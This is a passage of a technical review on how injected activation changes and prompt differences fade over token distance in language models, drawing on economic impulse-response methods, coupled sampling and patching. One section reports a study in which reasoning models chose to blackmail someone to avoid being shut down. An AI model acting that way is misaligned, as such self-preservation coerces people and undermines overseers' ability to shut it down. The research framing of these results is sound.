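With two layers, a prompt of 20 tokens and a gain of 0.5, a token at distance 180 attends to 200 positions. In layer 1, only the prompt contributes, adding 0.5 × 20/200, or 0.05. In layer 2, the prompt adds another 0.05. The 180 later tokens also contribute in layer 2. Their differences after layer 1 add up to 22.8, which adds 0.5 × 22.8/200, or 0.057. The total is 0.157.

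| Distance | Direct | Relayed | Total | Relayed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.085 | 0.585 | 15% |
| 180 | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.157 | 36% |
| 1,980 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 53% |

Between the last two rows, the direct part falls tenfold but the total falls only about sevenfold. With more layers, influence can pass through several tokens in turn, so the difference fades even more slowly.

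Xiang fitted the model to the curves of untrained Pythia-1b, with a separate gain for each layer, and it closely reproduced all 15. The fit for the first layer implied a prompt length of 28.8 tokens, compared with an actual average of 25.7. The model failed in the first layers of untrained Qwen, possibly because their feed-forward parts process what attention has just written.

### What the theorem bounds

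For real transformers, Xiang proves an upper limit on the difference after $L$ layers:

$$\delta_L(k) \le C\,\frac{P\,(L + \ln k)^{L-1}}{k}$$

The proof assumes that attention scores stay within a fixed range, which normalization guarantees in most current designs. It also assumes that the activations entering each normalization step never get too close to zero, which held on the texts Xiang checked. The $1/k$ factor comes from dilution, and the powers of the logarithm come from relay. In the simple model with uniform attention, the difference reaches this form, so the logarithms actually occur.

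The theorem therefore requires the decay to be almost as fast as $1/k$ at very long distances, but it does not predict the exponents in the table. Even the bound's slope is far from its limit at ordinary lengths. In a 16-layer model at distance 1,000, the bound falls with an exponent of only 0.35.

The constant $C$ is a bigger obstacle. The bound is informative only when $k$ is much larger than $P e^{D}$, where $D$ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores at a token. In untrained Pythia-160m, $D$ is typically about 2. After training, $D$ is 17 to 18 in the first three layers and larger in deep layers, so a 20-token prompt would need a continuation of hundreds of millions of tokens. Nobody has a theory that predicts the exponents measured in trained models.

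### Why the two shares stop adding up

In a real model, Xiang separated direct influence from relay by splitting what each attention layer writes. Whatever a token reads from the prompt counts as direct, and whatever it reads from the continuation counts as relay. For Pythia-160m, the relayed share of the squared difference at the longest distances was:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
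|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2% | 73% | 95% | 97% |
| Trained | 3% | 41% | 56% | 53% |

In the untrained model, the direct part of the effect fades with an exponent of about 0.7 in layers 2 to 11, while the relayed part hardly fades, so almost all of the effect left at the end is relayed. Training weakens relay early on. Forgetting sped up between steps 128 and 512 of 143,000, when the relayed part began to fade faster.

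The trained row is harder to interpret because the sum fades faster than either of its parts. In layers 6 to 11, the exponent is about 0.4 for the direct part, about 0.2 for the relayed part, and about 0.6 for their sum. This can happen if the two parts point in opposite directions. For example, suppose the direct part is 10 and the relayed part is −4 at some distance, so the sum is 6. At ten times that distance, they are 4 and −2.5, so the sum is 1.5. The parts have fallen to 40% and 63% of their earlier size, but the sum has fallen to 25%.

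This opposition arises partly because attention weights sum to one, so any attention that moves away from the prompt must move to the continuation.

 *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) writes out the effect for a single layer. For a later position $i$ and an earlier position $j$, a small change in $h_j$ changes $h_i$ at the next layer by

$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_j} = A_{ij} W_V W_O + \Big(\sum_{m \le i} \frac{\partial A_{im}}{\partial h_j}\, v_m\Big) W_O$$

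where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $v_m$ is the value vector at position $m$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the layer's value and output matrices. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* calls the two terms the value pathway and the score pathway. Through the score pathway, a change at one token alters how much a later token takes from all the others, including tokens that the intervention never touched. Xiang's split counts those changes as relay even when the other tokens carry no trace of the prompt. For trained models, Xiang therefore treats only the sum as reliable.

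Attention weights alone are no better a guide to how much information comes from the prompt. Trained models put a lot of attention on a few tokens that carry little content, called attention sinks, so the prompt can get a large weight while contributing little information.

Corrupting the tokens in between gives more direct evidence of relay. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) tested this on words that span several tokens, using pairs of words that differed only in their first token. Corrupting all the intermediate positions together lowered the study's measure at the last token by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. In five-token words, the joint effect was 1.6 times the sum of the effects of corrupting each position alone, because the intact intermediate tokens partly compensate for a single corrupted one. Corrupting one token at a time would therefore understate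 relay. Path patching extends this approach by intervening on chosen connections.

### Cancelling the dilution

If dilution causes the fading, giving the prompt back its share of attention should stop it. Xiang added $s \ln(N/P)$ to the attention score of each prompt token except the first, where $N$ is the number of tokens visible so far. At $s = 1$ and $N = 200$, this multiplies the weight of a token in a 20-token prompt by ten before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. A placebo gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation. In layer 11 of trained Pythia-160m, the results were:

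| Strength $s$ | Exponent, prompt boosted | Exponent, placebo | Rise in perplexity, prompt boosted | Rise in perplexity, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 16.1% | 10.3% |

The placebo slowed the fading a little, probably because the boosted tokens had already absorbed some information from the prompt. Boosting the prompt itself slowed it much more, so general damage to the model can't explain the result. In the untrained network, the same boost reduced the exponent from 0.35 to 0.06. Tuning the boost separately for each attention head stopped the fading in the trained model too, but raised perplexity by at least 140%.

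Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the forgetting. The test supports a slightly weaker claim, because a strong enough boost could also offset a decline caused by something else, such as a learned preference for recent tokens. Untrained networks provide better evidence for dilution, since uniform attention is enough to produce the observed decay in them.

### What carries over to an injection

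A changed prompt alters many tokens from the bottom layer upward, while a pulse alters one position from layer $\ell$ upward. In the simple model, effects add up, so changing one of the 20 prompt positions gives a twentieth of the response at every distance, or 0.0079 instead of 0.157 at distance 180. The curve keeps its shape and the relayed share stays the same. This is an inference from the model's equation and may not hold in a trained network.

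Later tokens first differ at layer $\ell+1$, so that layer corresponds to layer 1 in Xiang's experiment and has no relay. Injecting at a higher layer leaves fewer layers where relay can occur, so the decay should be closer to pure dilution.

The position of the injection also matters. Under uniform attention, a single token at position $t$ receives a share $1/(t+k)$ of the attention from $k$ positions later. For a token at position 500, this share falls by only 15% between distances 10 and 100, while the share of a 20-token prompt at the start of the text falls by 75% over the same range. By this reasoning, the effect of an injection late in a long text should hardly fade at first.

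Trained models don't behave this way, because they favour recent tokens. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, swapped single words within 600-word texts and measured how much each unit of GPT-2 changed at later positions. The response fell sharply with distance and fitted a mixture of a power law and an exponential:

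$$\theta(k) \approx c\,(k+1)^{-a} + (1-c)\,e^{-bk}$$

The weight $c$ on the power law rose from 0.11 in layer 1 to 0.27 in layer 11. Its exponent $a$ fell from 1.02 in layer 3 to 0.51 in layer 12, which is near Xiang's values for deep layers. In the untrained network, the response was spread evenly over the text, as expected with uniform attention.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere also found that in later layers a word's influence dropped at the end of its sentence, even though they had removed all punctuation and capital letters. Injecting at the end of a sentence could therefore produce a different effect from injecting in the middle, even when measured at the same distance from the injection. Averaging the response over many texts smooths out these drops.

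The theorem should also apply to injections, although Xiang does not discuss them. The proof relies on normalization's limits on what any one position can contribute to later ones, and a stronger injection can't exceed those limits. But the height of a prompt's curve does not carry over to injections. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* implies that changing one position leaves out whatever the rest of the changed prompt contributes.

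Direct evidence from activation edits is limited. *VERS* (2026) steered reasoning models by editing activations at paragraph breaks, then compared the probability of each token in two runs. For tokens right after an edited break, the probability changed by a median factor of 793. The edits could affect all other tokens only through the stored keys and values, and those tokens' probabilities changed very little. The edits thus acted almost entirely through the next token, but such a comparison could miss the effect of a concept that matters only at a few later words.

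### Why a short-lag VAR would mislead

In a stable VAR with a few lags, the response to a shock eventually shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The simple two-layer model shows how badly this can extrapolate. Suppose a researcher measures the response at distances 20 and 180 and predicts the response at 1,980:

| Method | Predicted response at distance 1,980 |
|---|---|
| Constant factor per token | 0.00000006 |
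| Power law | 0.037 |
| True value in the model | 0.021 |

The geometric forecast is too small by a factor of more than 300,000. The power-law forecast is much closer but still 74% too high, because the decay speeds up toward $1/k$ as the text gets longer.

Montiel Olea and colleagues warn economists about the same error. A vector autoregression (VAR) with few lags extrapolates from short-run correlations, so its estimated responses at long horizons look very precise even when they are wrong. The bias can be several times the standard error. Local projections avoid this problem, but they can't estimate responses at horizons longer than the data. Similarly, in a language model, one can measure the response at a given distance directly by running a text that long.

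Short measurements can't settle which kind of decay applies. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, had Llama-3.1-8B write poems of 100 tokens, then scored the same poems again after a prompt that asked for a rating instead of a poem. The average difference in token probability faded with position, and they fitted

$$y = 0.0427\,e^{-0.0083k} + 0.0016$$

to positions 10 to 100. At position 1,000, this curve gives 0.0016. A power law through its values at 10 and 100 gives 0.010, six times as much, and the poems are too short to show which is right. Even the floor of 0.0016 is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.0165. In two of the four other models that Marklová and colleagues tested, the difference between the two kinds of prompt did not fade to the level of a simple rewording.

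The two kinds of decay are compatible. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) derives a distribution of timescales for which many exponential decays average to a power law. For an exponent of 0.6, about 7% of the components would need a timescale above 100 tokens and 2% above 1,000. A concept direction could therefore fade geometrically while the whole activation follows a power law. A VAR with enough variables or lags could also approximate a power law, but only over a limited range.

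The mismatch also affects the total response. If a pulse of size 1 keeps 0.8 of its effect at each token, the total levels off at 5. If the effect instead falls as $k^{-0.6}$, the total is about 14 after 100 tokens and 38 after 1,000, and it keeps growing. A researcher who reports a total effect must therefore state how many tokens the sum covers.

### Features that last in ordinary text

A concept can stay active for hundreds of tokens even if injecting it has no lasting effect. In the toy model of on-topic and off-topic tokens, the topic stays more common than usual after an on-topic token, and the excess shrinks as $0.8^k$. The feature lasts because the words in the text keep reactivating it. When the text is held fixed, an injection has no effect from horizon 1 onward.

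If each period's value in an economic model is 0.8 times the last one plus a shock, the correlation between values $k$ periods apart and the response to a unit shock after $k$ periods are both $0.8^k$. Economists can ignore the distinction in this simple case. In a language model, the two can differ because every new token is a fresh input, which can keep a feature active even if its earlier activation has no effect.

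Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long features last in ordinary text. Let $p_j(t)$ be the activation's coordinate along feature $j$ at position $t$. Their measure is

$$R_j(k) = \frac{E[p_j(t+k) \mid j \text{ active at } t] - E[p_j(t)]}{E[p_j(t) \mid j \text{ active at } t] - E[p_j(t)]}$$

The persistence measure is 1 if the feature keeps its full strength after $k$ tokens, and 0 if it has returned to its average. The values fell more slowly in real documents than in sequences made of sentences from different documents, so part of the persistence comes from a document's overall subject.

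Luo and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder that gives each feature $j$ its own rate of decay $\lambda_j$:

$$s_j(t) = \lambda_j\, s_j(t-1) + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j(t)$$

Here $a_j(t)$ is the new activation at token $t$ and $s_j(t)$ is the running state. With $\lambda_j = 0.99$, half of the state remains after 69 tokens. Most features had short timescales and responded to particular words or letters. The slowest 1% tracked the subject of the text almost as well as features chosen using subject labels.

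These rates describe how best to reconstruct activations and don't measure how an intervention spreads. Luo and colleagues ran one causal test, in which a model judged whether an earlier passage contained a malicious instruction. Adding a direction built from slow features changed the judgement more than adding one built from other features. They added it at the last token of the question, just before the answer, so the result shows that the direction matters at that position but doesn't show that an injection hundreds of tokens earlier would have lasted.

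*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured the persistence of whole activations as the average product of standardized activations $k$ tokens apart. In five models, this autocorrelation grew with depth, and so did the number of consecutive tokens on which a typical feature stayed active. Shuffling the tokens' activations within each text removed most of the growth in feature persistence, so more frequent activation alone doesn't explain why deeper features last longer.

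They also removed one persistent feature at a time, which lowered the autocorrelation by 3% to 13%. Removing a feature that was active but not persistent lowered it by less than 1%. They subtracted the features from recorded activations and left the later activation unchanged, without rerunning the model. The calculation therefore shows which features account for the correlation, but not whether an earlier activation causes a later one.

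Cagnetta and Acevedo leave open whether layers with longer correlations also carry disturbances further. Results from Pythia-160m, which they and Xiang both studied, suggest they may not. The model's autocorrelation rises with depth, but Xiang's exponent goes from 0.61 in layer 3 to 0.66 in layer 11, so disturbances fade no more slowly in layer 11. Injecting disturbances along individual features while holding the text fixed, and plotting $R_j(k)$ beside the response, would test the question properly.

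### When the text does the remembering

A prompt can still affect a model's output after its trace in the activations has faded. Xiang let models write freely after different prompts, then trained a simple classifier to identify the prompt from the words in a short window of the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre, but it could still identify the prompt's language with an accuracy of 81% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, compared with 50% for guessing.

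Along a fixed text, the trace of the prompt's language faded almost as fast as that of a single word. In the deeper layers of Pythia-160m, the exponents were 0.54 to 0.65 for the language and 0.61 to 0.69 for the word. The language therefore survives through the generated words rather than through a lasting trace in the activations. The prompt makes the first words French, and those make the next ones French, until the model happens to switch. In Qwen, 4 to 11 of the 32 texts per scene switched, mostly to Chinese. The test used only three scenes and counted words without considering their order, so subtler traces of the other changes may have survived unnoticed.

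The theorem implies that two prompts followed by the same text give increasingly similar predictions for the next token as the text gets longer. But its upper limits on the differences add up without bound, so it doesn't rule out a lasting, cumulative influence that bypasses the text.

The same comparison could show how a brief injection at the start of a long calculation affects the format of the final answer, a question Zhu and Zhu leave open. A researcher could take a calculation that the model wrote without the injection, run the model on it with and without the injection at the start, and compare the probabilities of the two formats at the end. If the injection hardly changes those probabilities, its effect on the format comes through the words the model writes during the calculation.

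## Measuring the effect in freely generated text

When the model writes its own continuation, the altered words can carry the effect forward, as they did with the language of Xiang's prompts, but the text may also no longer line up word for word with what the untouched model writes. If the untouched model writes "She opened the door and left" and the altered model writes "She quietly opened the door and left", the texts differ at every position from the second word on, although they mean nearly the same thing. Subtracting activations position by position, which works for a fixed text, would mostly measure this one-word shift.

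*The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* compares texts of different lengths at equal fractions of their length. It measured how far the activations in ten languages were from those in English, both on reference translations and in free generation. The activations gradually came back together on the reference translations, but separated early and stayed apart in free generation. This contrast appeared in all ten languages and in 71% of the individual comparisons. Part of it may reflect what the model wrote, since two free descriptions of an image can mention different objects.

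### Outcomes that don't depend on alignment

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. From the same prompt, let the model write many continuations with the injection and equally many without it.
2. Score each continuation in a way that ignores exact positions. The score could be whether tokens 21 to 40 contain a French word, whether a certain statement appears anywhere, or what the final answer is.
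3. For each horizon or window of tokens, subtract the average score without the injection from the average score with it.
4. Calculate a standard error for each of these differences from the variation between continuations.

Tokens in the same text depend on one another, so the unit of observation is the continuation. A hundred continuations of 200 tokens count as 100 observations, not 20,000. To generalize beyond one prompt, the researcher needs many prompts and a standard error based on the variation between them. Looking at many horizons also makes false alarms more likely. If ten horizons were independent, at least one of their 95% confidence intervals would miss the true effect about 40% of the time.

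The number of continuations can be large. For an outcome that occurs at a rate $p$, with $n$ continuations per arm, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When the rate is around 0.5, a difference of 0.05 between arms equals two standard errors with 800 continuations per arm. At that sample size, the estimated difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about 1,570 continuations per arm.

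*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) checked how quickly this kind of noise falls as the number of continuations grows. The researchers generated 1,000 continuations from every token of two worked answers, split them into separate groups, and compared the groups' answers. The disagreement was almost exactly inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, as the formula predicts, so halving the error takes four times as many continuations.

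### Using the same random numbers in both runs

Much of this noise comes from luck in sampling. If both runs have the same luck, most of it cancels. The Gumbel-max trick makes this possible by separating the model's calculation from the random draw. For each token $w$ in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number $g_w$ from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the token's logit $\ell_w$, and picks the highest total:

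$$x_t = \arg\max_w\,(\ell_w + g_w), \qquad g_w = -\ln(-\ln u_w)$$

where each $u_w$ is uniform between 0 and 1. This gives every token exactly its usual probability. For a paired comparison, the researcher uses the same $g_w$ in both runs. Here is one step with three candidate tokens and an injection that raises the logit of "le" by 1:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total without injection | Total with injection |
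|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2.0 | 0.3 | **2.3** | 2.3 |
| a | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| le | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | **2.9** |

The injection changes the token here because the total for "le" was already close to the total for "the". If the noise for "le" had been 0.5, the injection would have raised its total only from 1.0 to 2.0, and both runs would have continued with "the".

A researcher who generates both texts can simply save the noise and replay it, as *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does to produce alternative versions of student writing. For a text that already exists, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, show how to draw noise that could have produced it. At each token, their method works in three steps:

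1. Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution centred on $\ln \sum_w e^{\ell_w}$, and assign it to the token that actually appears.
2. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution centred on its own logit and cut off at the winning total.
3. Subtract each token's logit from its total to get its noise.

The altered model then generates a text with this noise.

Pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes in a pair. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the earlier example needs about 160 pairs, or 320 texts instead of 1,600. With a rate near 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 means that the outcomes differ in only one pair in ten. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) finds that shared randomness can also reduce the number of samples needed to compare models on benchmarks.

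Pairing doesn't change the average effect, because each run on its own still follows the model's usual probabilities. But the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the altered text does depend on how the researcher forms the pairs, and the same study found that coupling can change the ranking of models in such comparisons. It's safer to score the texts separately and subtract the averages.

### When the pairs drift apart

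Shared noise helps only as long as the two texts stay similar. *Speculative Coupled Decoding for Training-Free Lossless Acceleration of Autoregressive Visual Generation* (2025) proves that, with shared noise, two models pick the same token with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1-D}{1+D}$$

where $D$ is the total probability that the change moves from some tokens to others. Applying this bound at every step gives the minimum share of pairs that are still identical, assuming that the injection keeps moving the same amount of probability:

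| Probability moved at each token | After 10 tokens | After 50 tokens | After 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 2% |
| 5% | 37% | 1% | 0% |

If pairs that have separated are no more alike than independent texts, the share of pairs that have not separated is roughly the correlation $\rho$. When the injection moves 1% of the probability at each token, the correlation is at least about 0.8 after 11 tokens and 0.14 after 100. The experiment could therefore need nearly 700 pairs at 100 tokens, compared with 160 at 11.

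A pulse should make fewer pairs of texts diverge than a sustained injection, because its effect on the predictions fades while the texts remain identical. Once one text contains an extra word, the shared noise is also misaligned, so the noise used to sample "door" in one text is used to sample a different word in the other. Far into the text, a pair may therefore be no more informative than two independent continuations, though sharing the noise usually does no harm.

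A reader may also use a paired text to claim how this particular text would have read under the injection. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that such claims depend on the assumed sampling mechanism, because different mechanisms can give the same token probabilities but different pairs. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that noise inferred from an observed token always raises that token's probability in the altered run. This could mislead if the token means something different there, as the answer "B" does when the options have changed order.

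### What shared noise revealed about side effects

Ravfogel and colleagues used these pairs to test how precisely common interventions work. They gave two models the first five words of each of 500 Wikipedia sentences, let them write up to 25 more tokens, and generated a paired text from an altered model. The alterations had nothing to do with most of the sentences, so a precise intervention should have left them nearly unchanged. Editing the weights of GPT-2 XL so that it placed the Louvre in Rome or koalas in New Zealand had the smallest side effects, but still changed 10% to 15% of the text. Steering activations toward honesty or a different gender, and fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, had larger side effects.

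They attribute much of the divergence to small changes in token choice that quickly add up. The edit distance can't distinguish a large change in the model from a tiny one that happened to alter an early word. Comparing the next-token probabilities along the original text would help tell them apart.

The Louvre edit was imprecise even in texts about the Louvre. Of 75 texts that had placed the museum in Paris, only 54.6% had a paired text that placed it in Rome. In one of these pairs, the museum's founding date also changed from 1308 to 1108, and its founder became Pope Hadrian. Some of these changes could be reasonable consequences of the edit, since a pope is a more likely founder for a museum in Rome. An economist would include such consequences in the total effect, so a researcher has to decide which changes count as side effects.

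### Differences of means, local projections and VARs

If chance alone decides which continuations get the injection, the difference between the two averages is an unbiased estimate at every horizon. A local projection gives the same estimate if it contains only the injection, but it can also include controls:

$$Y_{t+h} = \mu_h + \beta_h A_t + \gamma_h^\top W_{t-1} + \text{error}$$

Here $A_t$ is 1 if there is an injection at token $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_h$ is the injection's effect $h$ tokens later. The controls $W_{t-1}$, such as the prompt's topic or the concept's recent strength, must be measured before the injection. If they explain half of the variation in the outcome, the experiment needs half as many continuations.

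A local projection can also use many random pulses in one long text. A random draw at each token determines whether the software injects a pulse, so each later token provides evidence about several earlier pulses. Montiel Olea and colleagues explain that ordinary standard errors that allow for unequal variances are usually enough, even though the regression's errors at neighbouring times overlap. The main condition is that each pulse is unpredictable from past and future pulses, which independent random draws ensure.

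Because a VAR iterates a single equation, all the data help to estimate every horizon. This makes the estimates less noisy, but any error in the equation carries over too. Suppose each value is 0.85 times the last one, plus a new shock and a tenth of the previous shock. With unlimited data, a VAR with a single lag would give:

| Steps after the shock | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True response | 0.950 | 0.808 | 0.220 |
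| VAR with one lag | 0.874 | 0.763 | 0.259 |

Li, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2022), in *Local Projections vs. VARs*, measured this trade-off by simulating 6,000 sets of five variables from a model of 207 American data series. Local projections had less bias than VARs but much more variance at medium and long horizons. On average, a researcher would have to weight squared bias about four times as heavily as variance to be indifferent between the two methods. Versions of either method that pull estimates toward a smoother or simpler pattern were usually more accurate overall.

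Montiel Olea and colleagues also want reliable confidence intervals, so they instead recommend local projections, or VARs with so many lags that their intervals are about as wide. In one of their examples, a VAR misses dynamics that explain only 1% of the variance of its errors. With 100 observations and a VAR standard error 0.4 times that of the local projection, the VAR's bias could still be 2.29 standard errors. Its 90% interval would then contain the true response less than 30% of the time.

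Their advice suits language models even better than economies, because generating more text reduces the variance of a local projection but doesn't remove the bias of a badly specified VAR. An economist can't generate more historical data, so accepting some bias can be reasonable. It is rarely reasonable for a researcher who can run the model again, unless each continuation takes a lot of compute.

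### Spacing random pulses

With several pulses in one text, a later outcome can contain the effects of more than one. Nakakita and Nakatsuma (2026), in *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks*, study this problem for experiments that switch a treatment on and off over time, such as a temporary electricity price. Let $r$ measure how strongly each setting tends to persist, from 0 for independent draws to nearly 1 for long runs. If $g_\ell$ is the true effect after $\ell$ steps, a regression on the treatment alone estimates

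$$\beta_h = \sum_\ell g_\ell\, r^{|h-\ell|}$$

Suppose an injection has an effect of 1 immediately, 0.5 after one token, and none after that:

| Horizon | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Estimate with independent draws ($r = 0$) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Estimate with persistent draws ($r = 0.5$) | 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

When draws persist from one token to the next, the effect of an injection at token $t$ seems to last longer than it does. Controlling for the injections before and after token $t$ removes this error if the effects of the injections are additive.

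The best design depends on what the researcher wants to report. Independent draws give the most precise estimate of the effect at a single horizon. In Nakakita and Nakatsuma's benchmark formula, raising $r$ to 0.8, which gives runs of ten tokens on average, multiplies the variance at a middle horizon by 4.6. For the sum of the effects over ten horizons, the same change cuts the variance to a fifth. In their test with real London electricity data as the background, the variance for a cumulative effect was 3.4 to 4.4 times as high with independent draws as with long runs.

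In a language model, the combined effect of several pulses often differs from the sum of their separate effects, so controls can't fully correct for overlap. Injecting pulses less often reduces overlap but requires more text. If the software injects at 5% of tokens, only 36% of pulses have no other pulse in the next 20 tokens, and the experiment needs about five times as much text as one that injects at half of the tokens. At 1%, 82% of pulses have no other pulse in that window, but the experiment needs 25 times as much text. A simple compromise is to divide the text into long blocks, choose at random which blocks get a pulse, and place each pulse near the start of its block.

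Even a long gap between pulses may not be enough if the text carries the effect of one pulse to the next. The only clean solution is to return to the undisturbed text before each pulse. Many pulses in one text are more useful for finding the average response across moments, but that average can hide real differences between them. For example, Nakamura and Imai (2026) found in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* that the effect of a political argument on human readers depended on where in the text it appeared.

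### Resampling one sentence at a time

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used repeated generation to find which sentences in a model's written reasoning affect its answer. The study covered 20 solutions to hard maths problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each sentence, the researchers generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so the model wrote a new sentence there. They then compared the final answers, using only replacements that differed in meaning from the original.

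Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more influence than those that recalled facts or did calculations. This ranking depended on the outcome measured. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. Interrupting the model can hide the value of a plan because the model has to answer before carrying it out.

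They also measured an earlier sentence's effect on a later one without aligning the texts. They compared how often a sentence similar in meaning to the later one appeared anywhere in the continuations with and without the earlier one. The same method would work for injections, by comparing the share of continuations that mention an idea with and without the injection.

Removing a sentence doesn't always remove its idea, because the model may express the idea again later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models in a scenario where they could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The experimenters kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the text. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Plans were harder to remove, and removing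 them had a larger effect. But part of this result follows from the measure, which keeps only texts in which the idea never returns, and a text with no plan for blackmail will rarely end in blackmail.

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other texts had little effect on average. Sentences that the model produced at the insertion point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. The model may ignore or correct text that doesn't fit, so inserting unnatural text can lead researchers to underestimate an idea's influence. An injection that produces an unnatural activation could have the same problem. However, a sentence that the model wrote to express doubt may also introduce other changes, so it doesn't isolate doubt any better than a contaminated concept vector would.

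Another of their experiments shows that text can carry an influence after its source is removed. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and selected 40 cases in which the reasoning followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the first few sentences of that reasoning to a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices. For instance, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint.

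### Tokens where the text forks

Some effects depend on a single token. If a model answering a question about the British head of state writes that the year is 2021 rather than 2024, it may name Queen Elizabeth instead of King Charles. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, call these forking tokens. At each token of an answer by GPT-3.5, they generated many continuations from each likely alternative. They then used a statistical test to look for sudden changes in the distribution of final answers. In one example, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely until token 34, where the most likely answer abruptly changed to Mia Sara. Some forking tokens were punctuation marks.

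Forks matter for choosing where to inject. If the injection acts only through the next token, its effect on the final outcome is

$$\Delta o = \sum_w \Delta p(w)\, o_w$$

where $\Delta p(w)$ is the change in the probability of token $w$, and $o_w$ is the average outcome after that token. Suppose an injection moves 10 percentage points of probability from one token to another. If the outcome occurs 10% of the time after the first and 90% after the second, the injection raises its rate by 8 points. If the rates are 50% and 52%, it raises the rate by only 0.2 points. A researcher can estimate the $o_w$ once, without any injection, and use them to predict the effects of many injections that act this way.

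With few samples, sampling noise can look like a fork. *Forking Fast* found that with hundreds of continuations per token, most of the fluctuations disappeared and only a few sharp changes remained. The study therefore finds these changes first, then averages the results for neighbouring tokens between them. With 5 to 30 samples per token, this was as accurate as using three to five times as many samples.

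This method also reduces noise but adds some bias, and it has the same weakness as a short-lag VAR. Its 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time. At the largest forks, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. Sampling from only every 16th token usually missed forks. The experiments used multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, so the results may differ for open-ended writing.

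### One large push or many small ones

Very small interventions can change a whole text. In *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, shifting the activations toward English by 0.3% of their length switched every Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese answer to English. An opposite shift in higher layers restored the original language in 70% to 100% of answers. But these answers mentioned only 8% of the objects in the images, compared with 52% before, so most of the lost content was still missing after the language was restored.

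The study also compared different schedules for a correction meant to stop the model from describing objects that weren't there. It kept the total energy, the sum of the squared sizes of all the changes, almost equal:

| When the correction acted | Mentioned objects that weren't in the image | Objects in the image that the model mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.43% | 48.60% |
| Every token | 3.85% | 48.46% |
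| First step only | 3.83% | 47.77% |
| Every fourth token | 4.13% | 48.73% |

The study concludes that frequent small corrections give the best balance, and interprets this as support for the idea that small errors accumulate. But the comparison favours frequent corrections, because schedules with equal energy can differ in total push. At equal energy, correcting every fourth token allows each push to be twice as large, but the pushes add up to only half as much. The reduction in errors was also about half as large (0.30 points instead of 0.58), as expected if the effect is proportional to the total push.

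The single early correction is harder to explain this way. For a description of 100 tokens, it would be a tenth as large as the small corrections combined, yet it reduced errors just as much. An early correction seems to reduce errors far more for its size, perhaps because the whole description builds on the first words. The early correction also made the model mention slightly fewer real objects, so some of the improvement may come from more cautious descriptions.

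## Splitting the total effect into routes

A "French" vector injected at one word can make a later word French directly through attention, indirectly through activations at the tokens in between, or through French words the model has already written. Measuring the total effect doesn't separate these routes, so the researcher repeats the experiment with some of them blocked.

A mediator is anything on a route between the intervention and the outcome. The indirect effect passes through the mediator, and the direct effect bypasses it. According to *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), changing a component's output everywhere in a network gives its total effect on a later component, while changing only the copy that the later component receives gives its direct effect.

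### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes what every later component receives. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it therefore can't distinguish a chain, in which A affects C only through B, from a network in which A also affects C directly. Path patching can. The method comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mapped GPT-2 Small's circuit for the name task. It needs an original prompt, a new prompt, a sender (an attention head) and a receiver (such as the query input of a later head):

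1. Run both prompts and save the output of every head.
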